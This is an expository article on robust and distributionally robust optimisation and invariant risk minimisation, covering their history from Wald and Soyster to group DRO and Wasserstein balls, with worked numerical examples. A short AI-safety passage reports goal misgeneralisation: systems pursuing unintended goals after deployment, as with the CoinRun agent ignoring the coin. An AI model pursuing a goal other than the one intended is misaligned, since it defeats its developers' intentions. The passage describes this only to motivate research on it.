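# Robust optimisation against worst-case loss, and how it compares with learning invariant causal features across domains

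## Average loss, worst-case loss and domains

Robust optimisation is a family of methods for making decisions, or training predictive models, under uncertainty. The analyst specifies a set of possibilities and picks the option whose loss is smallest in the worst of them. Invariant learning is a younger family of methods from machine learning and causal statistics. It uses data gathered under several conditions to find features whose relation to the target (what the model predicts) stays the same under all of them. Both address the problem of models that do well on data like their training data but badly elsewhere. They differ in which failures they guard against, and in who has to say beforehand what those failures might be.

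A standard example, posed as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such photographs reaches a low error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

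*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the thought experiment with real photographs. It shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image tagger, gave to three pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with 0.99 confidence. For a picture taken by the sea, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third picture, the closest label was "mammal".

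### Loss, risk and spurious features

Loss is the penalty for one prediction. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training usually relies on a smoother version such as cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it was. Risk is the expected loss under a given distribution. For a model $f$, inputs $x$, targets $y$ and a distribution $P$ it is

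$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

We have only a sample from $P$, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimises the average loss on the pooled training data.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. To complete the example with invented figures, suppose that the two sets are the same size, that each has as many camels as cows, that camels stand in the desert as often as cows stand on grass, and that judging by the animal's shape misclassifies 18% of the pictures of each animal because of blur and odd angles. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" then misclassifies 20% of the first country's pictures and 10% of the second's, or 15% of the pool. ERM therefore picks the background over shape, which is the correct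 result of minimising average error on these data.

The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target can change elsewhere. The animal's shape is a causal feature, one that directly helps to produce the target. It does so because the label in such a dataset is what a person wrote down after looking at the picture. One speaker defends this reading in the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. The other reports a contrary view about handwritten digits, which she credits to Bernhard Schölkopf, that the writer has a digit in mind first and the pixels are its effect. Which features count as causal therefore depends on an account of how the data were produced, and people can disagree about that account.

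An intervention changes the mechanism that produces one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Driving the herd to the beach is an intervention on the background, and it doesn't change how people get from the look of the animal to the word "cow". Formally, each variable has an equation that gives it as a function of its direct causes plus noise, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations.

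*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a toy model of this situation. The target is $+1$ or $-1$ and always equals the sign of a core feature. A second, spurious feature agrees with the target with probability $p_e$, where $e$ indexes the conditions under which the data were collected. An intervention on the spurious feature changes only $p_e$. In the cow example, the background is the spurious feature, and $p_e$ is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. On a coast where many cattle graze, it might be 0.1.

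### Domains, and what shuffling throws away

A domain is a source or condition under which data are collected, with its own distribution. Many papers call it an "environment". The two countries are domains. Beery and colleagues, who worked with automatic wildlife cameras, treat each camera location as a domain, with its own vegetation, mix of species, weather and type of camera. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, labels every example with its domain $d$, so each data point is a triple $(x, y, d)$. For example, $d$ can be the region shown in a satellite image or the scaffold (the core structure) of a molecule.

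A domain label records only where an example came from, so nobody has to mark spurious features, or even suspect any, to provide one. Domain labels make it possible to compare correlations across domains. In the pooled photographs, 85% of the green pictures show cows, and any random half of the pool gives the same figure up to chance. Of the pictures whose animal looks like a cow, 82% show cows, which seems to be the same kind of correlation, only slightly weaker. When the pool is split by country, the first figure is 80% in one country and 90% in the other, while the second is 82% in both.

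Shuffling data from several sources without keeping a record of the source makes that comparison impossible. Arjovsky and colleagues give the well-known example of MNIST, a popular dataset derived from the NIST collection of handwritten digits. The NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. This brings the two distributions closer together, as the usual theory of learning requires, but it removes the evidence about what holds from one writer to the next. Because the mix is a product of the shuffling, nothing guarantees that later data will arrive in the same mix.

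Only some ways of splitting a dataset produce useful domains. Two random subsets of one dataset share a distribution, so an analyst learns nothing from comparing them. Splitting on an arbitrary variable does produce differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the analyst is looking for. Someone has to know that the split reflects a real difference in how the data arose.

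A group is a subset of the data defined by attributes such as label and background. Cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand are four groups, and one domain may contain all of them. The distinction between groups and domains matters because test data can differ from training data in more than one way. *WILDS* separates domain generalisation, where the test domains are absent from training, from subpopulation shift, where the domains are the same but their proportions change. Testing on photographs from a third country is domain generalisation, while testing on photographs from the same countries, with most now coming from the first, is subpopulation shift.

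### Three objectives

The table below compares the methods in these terms. $R_e$ is the risk in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, which contains the data values, inputs or distributions over which the worst case is taken (here, distributions). In the last row, the model consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final rule $w$, which turns the features into a prediction.

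| Objective | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | $\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ | Make the average loss on the pooled training data as small as possible. |
| Worst-case loss (minimax) | $\min_f \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Make the largest expected loss over the uncertainty set as small as possible. |
| Average loss under an invariance condition | $\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)$ subject to $w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)$ for every $e$ | Make the average loss over domains small, using only features on which one final rule is optimal in every domain. |

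The last row is the objective of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its sum over domains equals the average loss up to a constant factor, so IRM differs from minimising average loss only in the condition that a single final rule be optimal in every domain. Under cross-entropy or squared error, the best prediction from a feature is the conditional probability of the target given that feature. Given a green background, the probability that the animal is a cow is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so no single final rule is optimal in both. Given a cow-like shape, the probability is 0.82 in both countries, so the condition holds.

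A representation that discards everything also passes the test, because without any information about the picture the best prediction is 0.5 in either country. The objective therefore keeps the average loss, which rules out this solution. Whether a representation passes also depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, "green, so cow" is the best final rule in both countries, so the background passes.

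The minimax objective in the middle row is incomplete in a different way, because it can't be evaluated until someone specifies $\mathcal{Q}$. The same formula can favour different rules depending on that choice. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the two countries, the background rule has a worst-case error of 20% and the shape rule 18%, so the shape rule is better. If we add a foggy country where the shape rule is wrong on 45% of pictures and the background rule on 20%, the background rule is better. If we replace the foggy country with a coastal one where the background rule is wrong on 90% of pictures and the shape rule on 18%, the shape rule is better again.

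### What goes into the uncertainty set

In operations research, where robust optimisation developed, the set usually contains data values, such as the demand a warehouse will face or the coefficients in a cost calculation. If $x$ is the decision and $c$ a vector of uncertain costs from a set $\mathcal{C}$, the problem is $\min_x \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} c^{\top}x$. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) contrasts this with stochastic optimisation, which needs a known or estimated probability distribution for the uncertain data. Robust optimisation needs only the set, which the user has to specify. One of the basic assumptions listed in the guide is that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences if and only if the actual data fall inside the set, and the method guarantees nothing about data outside it.

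The set can instead contain small changes to each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem for image classifiers, with model parameters $\theta$, as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here the maximum is inside the expectation. An imagined adversary adds to each picture separately whichever permitted change $\delta$ most damages the prediction. Mądry and colleagues first specify the attack model, the set $S$ of permitted changes, and then adapt the training to it. Their $S$ lets each pixel value change by at most a small fixed amount, which roughly captures the changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person. Moving a cow from grass to sand falls far outside this set, because it changes the colour of most of the background.

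Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst-case expected loss over a set of probability distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this the ambiguity set and define it as a family of distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information. One common choice is a ball containing every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. Whether the ball includes a particular shift depends on its radius and on how the analyst measures distance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, note that such a general set covers a wide range of shifts, but the worst of them may be implausible, and training for it makes a model overly pessimistic.

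Their alternative is to build the uncertainty set from $m$ labelled groups in the training data, with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The set contains every mixture of these distributions. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with that loss. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the maximum of $m$ group losses. This is group DRO, and the same calculation works with domains in place of groups. Sagawa and colleagues assume that group labels are available in training but not at test time, so the model cannot take the label as an input.

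Zhao notes that a set of target domains that is too large includes domains with arbitrary labels, and no model can do well on all of them, but a set that is too narrow may leave out the shift that actually happens. He suggests building the set from what people know about the application, such as hospitals, regions, time periods, user groups or prompt templates.

In invariant learning, Arjovsky and colleagues also want low risk in the worst domain, but they define the set of domains by what must not change instead of listing them. The set includes hypothetical domains, such as one in which the Sun has been switched off. An intervention is valid if it does not change the expected target given its direct causes, keeps the target's noise within a finite range, and creates no causal loops. Everything else may vary. The user therefore does not have to list worst cases, but must assume which mechanism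 stays fixed and supply training domains that differ enough to reveal it.

### Conditions absent from training

These methods matter for AI safety because deployed systems meet conditions that were absent from their training. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions, lists several such conditions, including adversarial pressure, interaction with other agents, and tasks too complicated for human overseers to evaluate. A system that pursues the intended goal throughout training may competently pursue a different one after deployment.

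The survey again gives the simplistic example of green grass and the label "cow". An example closer to AI agents is the video game CoinRun, where a trained agent often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin after researchers had moved it elsewhere. Ji and colleagues' list of training methods for this problem includes DRO, IRM and, as the starting point, ERM. They are more concerned with whether a system's objectives survive the change of conditions than with whether its skills do.

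## 1939 to 2004: minimax in statistics and robust linear programming

Abraham Wald, a statistician, made the least bad worst case into a formal rule of choice in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a book of 1950. He treated a statistical problem as a game for two players. The statistician moves first and picks a decision $d$, which may be a whole procedure for turning data into an estimate. Nature, an imagined opponent, sees the choice and picks the state of the world $s$ that makes it look worst. If $L(d,s)$ is the resulting loss (or the risk, where the data are random), the rule is

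$$\min_{d}\ \max_{s}\ L(d,s).$$

In an ordinary two-player game, neither side knows the other's move in advance. Here nature always moves second, so the statistician doesn't have to guess its move and only needs to work out the worst response to each option and compare the results.

### Largest loss and largest regret

Take two options and two states, with these losses:

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest loss | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
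|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Wald's rule picks A, whose largest loss is 4, against 6 for B. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed applying minimax to regret instead, where regret is the loss of a choice minus the loss of the best choice in the same state. B's largest regret is 2, because in state 2 it loses 6 and A loses 4, while A's largest regret is 3, in state 1. Minimax regret therefore picks B.

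The case for regret is easiest to see if some misfortune adds 5 to every loss in state 1. The losses become (9, 4) for A and (6, 6) for B, and Wald's rule switches from A to B, although the gap between the options hasn't changed in either state. The regrets stay as they were. But regret has an oddity of its own. Add a third option C with losses (10, 1), which neither rule would choose. The best loss in state 2 drops to 1, B's largest regret rises to 5, A's stays at 3, and minimax regret now picks A. The ranking of A and B depends on what else is on the menu. (Regret comes back in machine learning for much the same reason that Savage had, because some domains are harder than others for any model.)

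The standard objection to both rules is that they ignore probabilities. If state 1 has probability $p$, the expected loss is $6-5p$ for B and 4 for A, so B is better on average whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4. At $p=0.99$, B's expected loss is 1.05, but Wald's rule still picks A. Someone who follows it here chooses as if state 2 had a probability of at least 0.6, whatever the evidence.

The usual reply is that often nobody has the probabilities. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, note that the uncertainty may not be random, and that even when it is, its distribution is hard to identify, especially in large problems. A bridge engineer, for example, can say what loads the bridge must carry, but can hardly say how often each combination will occur over its life, and violating the constraints may mean a collapse. This reply defends minimax where probabilities are missing,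 but doesn't help someone who has a decent estimate of $p$ and declines to use it. By the 1960s, Herbert Scarf and Peter Huber had taken a middle course, optimising for the worst case over a set of distributions.

### Soyster's linear programme

A linear programme is the problem of choosing quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to minimise a linear cost while satisfying linear inequalities. For example, the inequality $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$ might require a production plan to use no more steel than the factory has, where $a_j$ is the steel needed for a unit of product $j$ and $b$ is the stock. If the $a_j$ are uncertain, a plan that uses exactly $b$ according to their estimated values may need more steel than the factory has.

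In 1973 A. L. Soyster proposed accepting only plans that satisfy the constraints for all data in a given set. This is Wald's rule with an infinite loss for breaking a constraint. Soyster let each column of the coefficient table (the coefficients for one product) lie anywhere in its own convex set, and required the quantities to be nonnegative. He showed that the problem then reduces to an ordinary linear programme in which every coefficient takes its largest possible value.

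The result is easy to compute and very cautious. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the column-wise case "extremely conservative" because it protects against every entry taking its worst value at once. In their example, an investor has $1 to spread over 150 shares, each with a known range of returns. Soyster's set leads the investor to put everything into the single share with the best worst-case return instead of diversifying. Apart from two follow-up papers, by Falk in 1976 and Singh in 1982, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of no work in mathematical programming that had taken the approach further.

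Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski at the Technion in Haifa revived the approach in the late 1990s, as did Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, working independently. Control engineers already worked with sets of possible disturbances, and new interior-point algorithms could solve much larger convex problems than before. One motivating example in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 1998 paper is a cantilever arm of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one given force. They measured the arm's compliance, the energy it stores when it bends, which is lower for a stiffer arm, and scaled it so that the best design scored 1. A force a tenth as large, applied elsewhere, raised the compliance above 3,360. They then redesigned the arm for an ellipsoid of forces that contained the original force and every force up to a tenth of its size. The new arm's compliance was 1.0024 under the original force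 and at most 1.003 under the smaller ones.

### The robust counterpart of one constraint

The robust counterpart of an uncertain problem is an ordinary problem whose constraints must hold for all data in the uncertainty set. This turns a single uncertain inequality into infinitely many, but solving for the worst case analytically makes the problem manageable.

Write each coefficient as $a_j=\bar a_j+\hat a_j\zeta_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is its nominal value, $\hat a_j\ge 0$ the scale of its possible error, and $\zeta_j$ an unknown number. The constraint holds for every $\zeta$ in a set $Z$ exactly when it holds for the worst one:

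$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j+\max_{\zeta\in Z}\sum_j \hat a_j x_j\zeta_j\ \le\ b.$$

Suppose first that $Z$ lets each $\zeta_j$ range over the interval from $-1$ to $1$ independently of the others. Each term of the inner sum is then largest when $\zeta_j$ has the sign of $x_j$ and size 1, and the counterpart is

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j+\sum_j \hat a_j|x_j|\ \le\ b.$$

Replacing $|x_j|$ by a new variable $y_j$ with $-y_j\le x_j\le y_j$ makes this linear. It is Soyster's answer in slightly more general dress.

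Now let $Z$ be a ball, $\sum_j\zeta_j^2\le\Omega^2$, which makes the set of possible coefficients an ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the inner sum is at most $\Omega$ times the length of the vector with entries $\hat a_jx_j$, and it reaches that value when $\zeta$ points the same way. So the counterpart is

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j+\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2x_j^2}\ \le\ b.$$

The square root makes this constraint nonlinear, but it has a convenient form: the length of a vector that depends linearly on $x$ must not exceed a linear function of $x$. The pairs of a vector and a number at least as large as its length form a convex cone, and problems with such constraints are called conic quadratic programmes. According to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, interior-point methods solve them in polynomial time, with about as much computation as linear programmes of similar size.

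The ellipsoid excludes the corners of the box, where all the errors take their worst values at once. Suppose that 100 coefficients can each shift the left-hand side by up to 1. The interval counterpart requires a margin of 100, while the ellipsoid with $\Omega=3$ requires $3\sqrt{100}=30$. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation with the smaller margin is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$, here about 1.1%, so the extra margin of 70 protects only against outcomes that are together at most that likely.

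The 1.1% bound holds even when the uncertainty set contains no case that can happen. If each $\zeta_j$ is always either $-1$ or $1$, then every possible $\zeta$ has length 10 and lies outside a ball of radius 3. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski make the same observation about their investor and stress that the ellipsoid is in no sense an approximation of the possible returns. An uncertainty set can therefore set a safety margin without describing what might occur, and the guarantee then depends on the assumptions about the errors, which here are independence and symmetry.

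*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) uses an antenna design problem to show how the choice of uncertainty set affects performance. The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings, and the designer picks a weight for each to keep the signal within a narrow band at the angles of interest and as weak as possible elsewhere. The nominal optimum, which assumes exact weights, has a stray signal of 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the stray signal in 100 samples lay between 97 and 536, which makes the design useless. The robust design based on an interval set had a stray signal of 0.110, and the one based on an ellipsoidal set had 0.065. Neither level changed by more than about 10% even with errors of 2%, twenty times what the designs were built for, though the ellipsoidal design then went slightly outside the signal band, by at most 0.009.

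### The NETLIB study

Antennas and trusses might be unusually sensitive to small changes. To find out how common the problem was, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test algorithms. They had no information about the accuracy of the data, so they guessed which coefficients were uncertain. They treated coefficients of equality constraints as exact, along with simple fractions with denominators up to 100. They treated a coefficient such as 8.598819 as uncertain because it probably came from measuring some technological process.

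They then solved each problem with the nominal data and shifted the uncertain coefficients by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In 6 of those the violation was over 100%, and in one, PILOT4, it reached 210,000%.

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how such a small error can matter. It requires the difference between two quantities to be at least 23.4, and at the nominal solution each quantity is nearly 105,000. An error of 0.1% in the coefficients used to calculate one of them can shift the difference by 105, or 450% of the required value. (The 2002 paper prints this perturbation as 0.01%, but that would give only 45%.) An optimiser tends to find solutions this sensitive to error because it looks for ones in which constraints hold with no margin.

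According to the abstract, robust solutions of the same problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality". Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already offered an explanation in 1998: practical problems often have a large region of nearly optimal solutions, and ordinary optimisation returns a point on its edge, while the robust counterpart tends to return one further inside. That is plausible, and it fits the cantilever arm. But the study used tiny perturbations, so its result is only about protection against those. The other 77 problems did not fail by 50%, so the study is a better reason to check for fragility than to assume it.

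### A budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, then both at MIT, wanted the moderation of the ellipsoid without its square root. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, which *Operations Research* published in 2004, start from the thought that the coefficients of a constraint are unlikely to all go wrong together. They keep the intervals and add a budget $\Gamma$, the number of coefficients that may move to the bad end of their intervals at once. For a whole number $\Gamma$, and with $J$ the set of uncertain coefficients in the constraint, the margin is

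$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\max_{S\subseteq J,\ |S|=\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j|x_j|,$$

the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest effects. With $\Gamma=0$ this is the nominal problem and with $\Gamma=|J|$ it is Soyster's.

Checking every subset $S$ would take far too long, but duality removes the need. The margin equals the largest value of $\sum_j \hat a_j|x_j|z_j$ over numbers $z_j$ between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most $\Gamma$. This is a linear programme, and its dual is to minimise $\Gamma q+\sum_j p_j$ over non-negative $q$ and $p_j$ with $q+p_j\ge\hat a_j|x_j|$. The two have the same optimal value. Any admissible $q$ and $p_j$ give an upper bound on the margin, so the constraint is safe as soon as one such choice satisfies

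$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Gamma q+\sum_{j\in J}p_j\ \le\ b.$$

Replacing $|x_j|$ with $y_j$, as before, makes the whole formulation linear. This is most useful for problems with yes-or-no decisions, where the nonlinear ellipsoidal form is hard to work with.

If no more than $\Gamma$ coefficients change, the solution is certain to satisfy the constraint. If more change, and the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most

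$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2|J|}\right).$$

For the 100 coefficients above, $\Gamma=30$ gives the same 1.1% bound and the same margin of 30 as the ellipsoid. Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, under which a budget of 24.3 keeps the risk of violating the constraint to 1% for 100 uncertain coefficients, and a budget of 33.9 does so for 200. With only 5 uncertain coefficients, the budget must be 5, which is as conservative as assuming that all of them take their worst values.

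Their knapsack example has 200 items and a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has a nominal weight between 20 and 29, which may be off by 10% either way, and a value between 16 and 77. The best load is worth 5,592 if the uncertainty is ignored. Full protection reduces this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. Such a loss of value is the "price of robustness" in the paper's title. With $\Gamma=36.8$ the load is worth 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.57%.

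The loss from robustness can be much larger for the same problem with a different uncertainty set. Bertsimas and Sim let the uncertain coefficients in PILOT4 vary by 2%, two hundred times as much as in the NETLIB study. Full protection then worsened the optimum by 7.11%, and a smaller margin, with a violation probability of 2.3%, still worsened it by 6.90%. The errors can cancel only a little because no constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients.

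### What the analyst has to supply

These methods all take the uncertainty set as given. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list specifying reasonable sets as one of the method's two major challenges, and the mathematics doesn't determine which set to use. In the examples above, the set came from a guess about rounding, an engineer's allowance of a tenth of the main load, or an assumption that errors are independent. The independence assumption is the most fragile. If a common cause pushes all 100 coefficients to the same end of their intervals, upwards half the time and downwards the other half, a margin of 30 fails in half of all cases. Bertsimas and Sim's version for correlated data applies the budget to a few underlying sources of error instead of individual coefficients, but the modeller has to know what those sources are.

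When the decision must be fixed before the data arrive, the robust problem can also be harder than any single version of the problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small programme with two uncertain coefficients that always add up to 2. Every version of it has a solution with the same optimal value, but the robust counterpart has no solution because no single decision works for all versions. They prove that the difference between the robust problem and its worst single version disappears when the data of different constraints vary independently and the possible decisions are bounded.

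The other challenge is computational. The derivations above worked because the inner maximum had a formula or a linear dual. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that for convex quadratic constraints, a single ellipsoid as the uncertainty set still leads to a tractable problem, but an intersection of several ellipsoids in general makes it NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and most experts doubt that one exists. Where no reformulation is available, Gorissen and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a few scenarios, searching for one that makes the solution violate a constraint, adding it to the list and repeating. This often takes few rounds, but it relies on a search that can find such a scenario.

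A larger uncertainty set gives more protection but a worse guaranteed value, and the right size depends on how wrong the data are. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, illustrate this with a portfolio of ten assets and 300 months of past returns. They compared three robust formulations with an exact stochastic one, which took the historical returns as the true distribution. On those returns the exact method did best, as expected, but by at most 2 to 3 percentage points in the probability of a loss, and the set with a budget looked too cautious. When they randomly changed each return by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio always beat the stochastic ones, and the results for the budgeted set hardly changed. This was a single random trial, though they describe such results as typical.

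Even with a well-chosen set, options can tie on worst-case loss. An option with losses (2, 4) has the same largest loss as one with losses (4, 4), so Wald's rule ranks them equally, although the first is never worse and sometimes better. Robust programmes can therefore return the inferior option. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy from Iancu and Trichakis, which is to optimise first for the worst case and then for the nominal data, while holding the worst-case value at the level already reached.

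## 1958 to 2018: worst cases over distributions and over inputs

Robust optimisation over a set of values treats every value in the set alike. If a newsvendor may sell anything between 40 and 160 papers a day, the method prepares for 40 every day, however rare such days are. Stochastic optimisation does use the frequencies, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that its solutions can be sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. (Different fields call this effect overfitting or the optimiser's curse.)

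Taking the worst case over a set of distributions is a compromise between stochastic and robust optimisation. If the set contains a single distribution, the problem is stochastic optimisation. If it contains every distribution on the range from 40 to 160, the worst of them puts all its weight on the worst value, so the problem becomes robust optimisation. Useful sets lie between these extremes, and researchers have built them in several ways.

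### Scarf's newsvendor and moment sets

Kuhn and colleagues note that the idea is commonly credited to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of an inventory problem. A newsvendor orders $q$ papers at cost $c$ each and sells them at price $p$ each. Unsold papers are worthless. Scarf assumed that the newsvendor knows only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the demand $D$, and chooses $q$ to maximise expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

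The number of papers sold is $\min(q,D)=\tfrac12(q+D-|q-D|)$, so the worst distribution is the one with the largest average gap between order and demand. That average can't exceed the root mean square gap, $\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}$, and a distribution with only two possible demands reaches it. The worst-case expected profit is therefore

$$\frac p2\Big(q+\mu-\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}\Big)-cq,$$

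and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

With a mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a price of 10 and a cost of 2, the newsvendor should order 115 papers. The worst distribution then has a demand of 90 on 80% of days and 140 on the rest, and the expected profit is 720. Someone who knew that demand was normally distributed would order about 117, so not knowing the shape of the distribution hardly changes the order. Using robust optimisation over demands from 40 to 160, the newsvendor would order 40 papers, for a profit of 320.

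Scarf's set, a moment set, contains every distribution with the stated mean and variance. It excludes any change in the mean, so the figure of 720 no longer applies if average demand drops to 80. It also includes implausible distributions, such as the one in which demand is always exactly 90 or 140, which a month of sales records would rule out. More data improve the estimates of the mean and variance, but the set never shrinks to the true distribution.

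### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which most of the data come from a distribution $P$ and a small fraction $\varepsilon$ from anywhere at all:

$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,\qquad H\text{ arbitrary}.$$

Huber was concerned with errors in data already collected, such as a measurement with a misplaced decimal point. To learn about $P$, the statistician gives such points less influence. DRO instead uses similar sets of distributions to prepare for future data that may be worse than the sample, so it gives more weight to the points with the highest loss, even if these are typing errors. According to Kuhn and colleagues, optimising for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst reproduces many of the estimators of robust statistics.

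If we take Huber's model as an uncertainty set for future data, the worst-case risk of a model $f$ is $(1-\varepsilon)R_P(f)$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss that any input can cause. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the set includes distributions where 5% of the photographs show cows on beaches, or anything else, but excludes photographs from a country where most cows stand on sand. The worst-case risk is also not much help in choosing a classifier. If the loss only counts errors, the extra term is $\varepsilon$ for every model that can make an error, so these models rank as they do under average error.

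### Reweighting: divergence balls and the worst fraction

From the 2010s, researchers put all distributions within some distance of the training distribution into the set. The radius can shrink as data accumulate, until the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation. A popular measure of distance is an $f$-divergence,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q}{P}\right)\right],$$

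where $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$. The ratio $Q/P$ is the factor by which an adversary raises or lowers the weight of an example. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Consider four examples with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Each has a weight of 1/4, so the average loss is 0.65. If the adversary can at most double any weight, it puts 1/2 on each of the two examples with the highest losses, and the worst-case mean is $\tfrac12(2.0+0.3)=1.15$.

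This is the average over the worst half of the data. More generally, if no weight may grow by more than a factor $1/\alpha$, the worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$, which people in finance call conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). We can calculate it without sorting the examples, as

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

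Here $\eta$ is a threshold that separates the worst fraction from the rest. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\eta=0.3$, the formula gives $0.3+2\cdot\tfrac{1.7}{4}=1.15$ again. The link to finance is general, since every risk measure that satisfies the standard coherence axioms and a technical continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

A KL ball does not cap individual weights. The worst distribution in it gives each data point a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where the radius determines $\gamma$. In the example, a radius of about 0.39 gives $\gamma=1$. The data point with loss 2.0 then receives 67% of the weight, and the worst-case mean is 1.40.

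These sets contain distributions that change the mix of cases already in the data, such as more night-time pictures or fewer patients from one hospital. They exclude new inputs, because an input with probability zero under $P$ still has probability zero after multiplying by any factor. In practice $P$ is the training sample, so if the sample has no cows on beaches, neither does any distribution in the ball around it.

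### Moving: Wasserstein balls and regularisation

The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance that the mass of $P$ must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. A ball of radius $r$ around the training data therefore includes distributions with unseen inputs, either many close to training examples or a few far from them. It excludes distributions that would require moving much of the data a long way.

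For linear models this kind of robustness turns out to be a familiar technique. Suppose that a classifier gives an input the score $w^\top x$, that labels $y=\pm1$ can't change, and that the loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ of the margin $m=y\,w^\top x$. Moving an input by a distance $d$ (ordinary Euclidean distance) lowers the margin by at most $d\lVert w\rVert_2$. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1 in size, so the loss rises by at most the same amount. Since the average move is at most $r$, the average loss rises by at most $r\lVert w\rVert_2$. The adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes by moving a tiny fraction of the data very far in the worst direction, where the slope approaches 1. Hence

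$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+r\,\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

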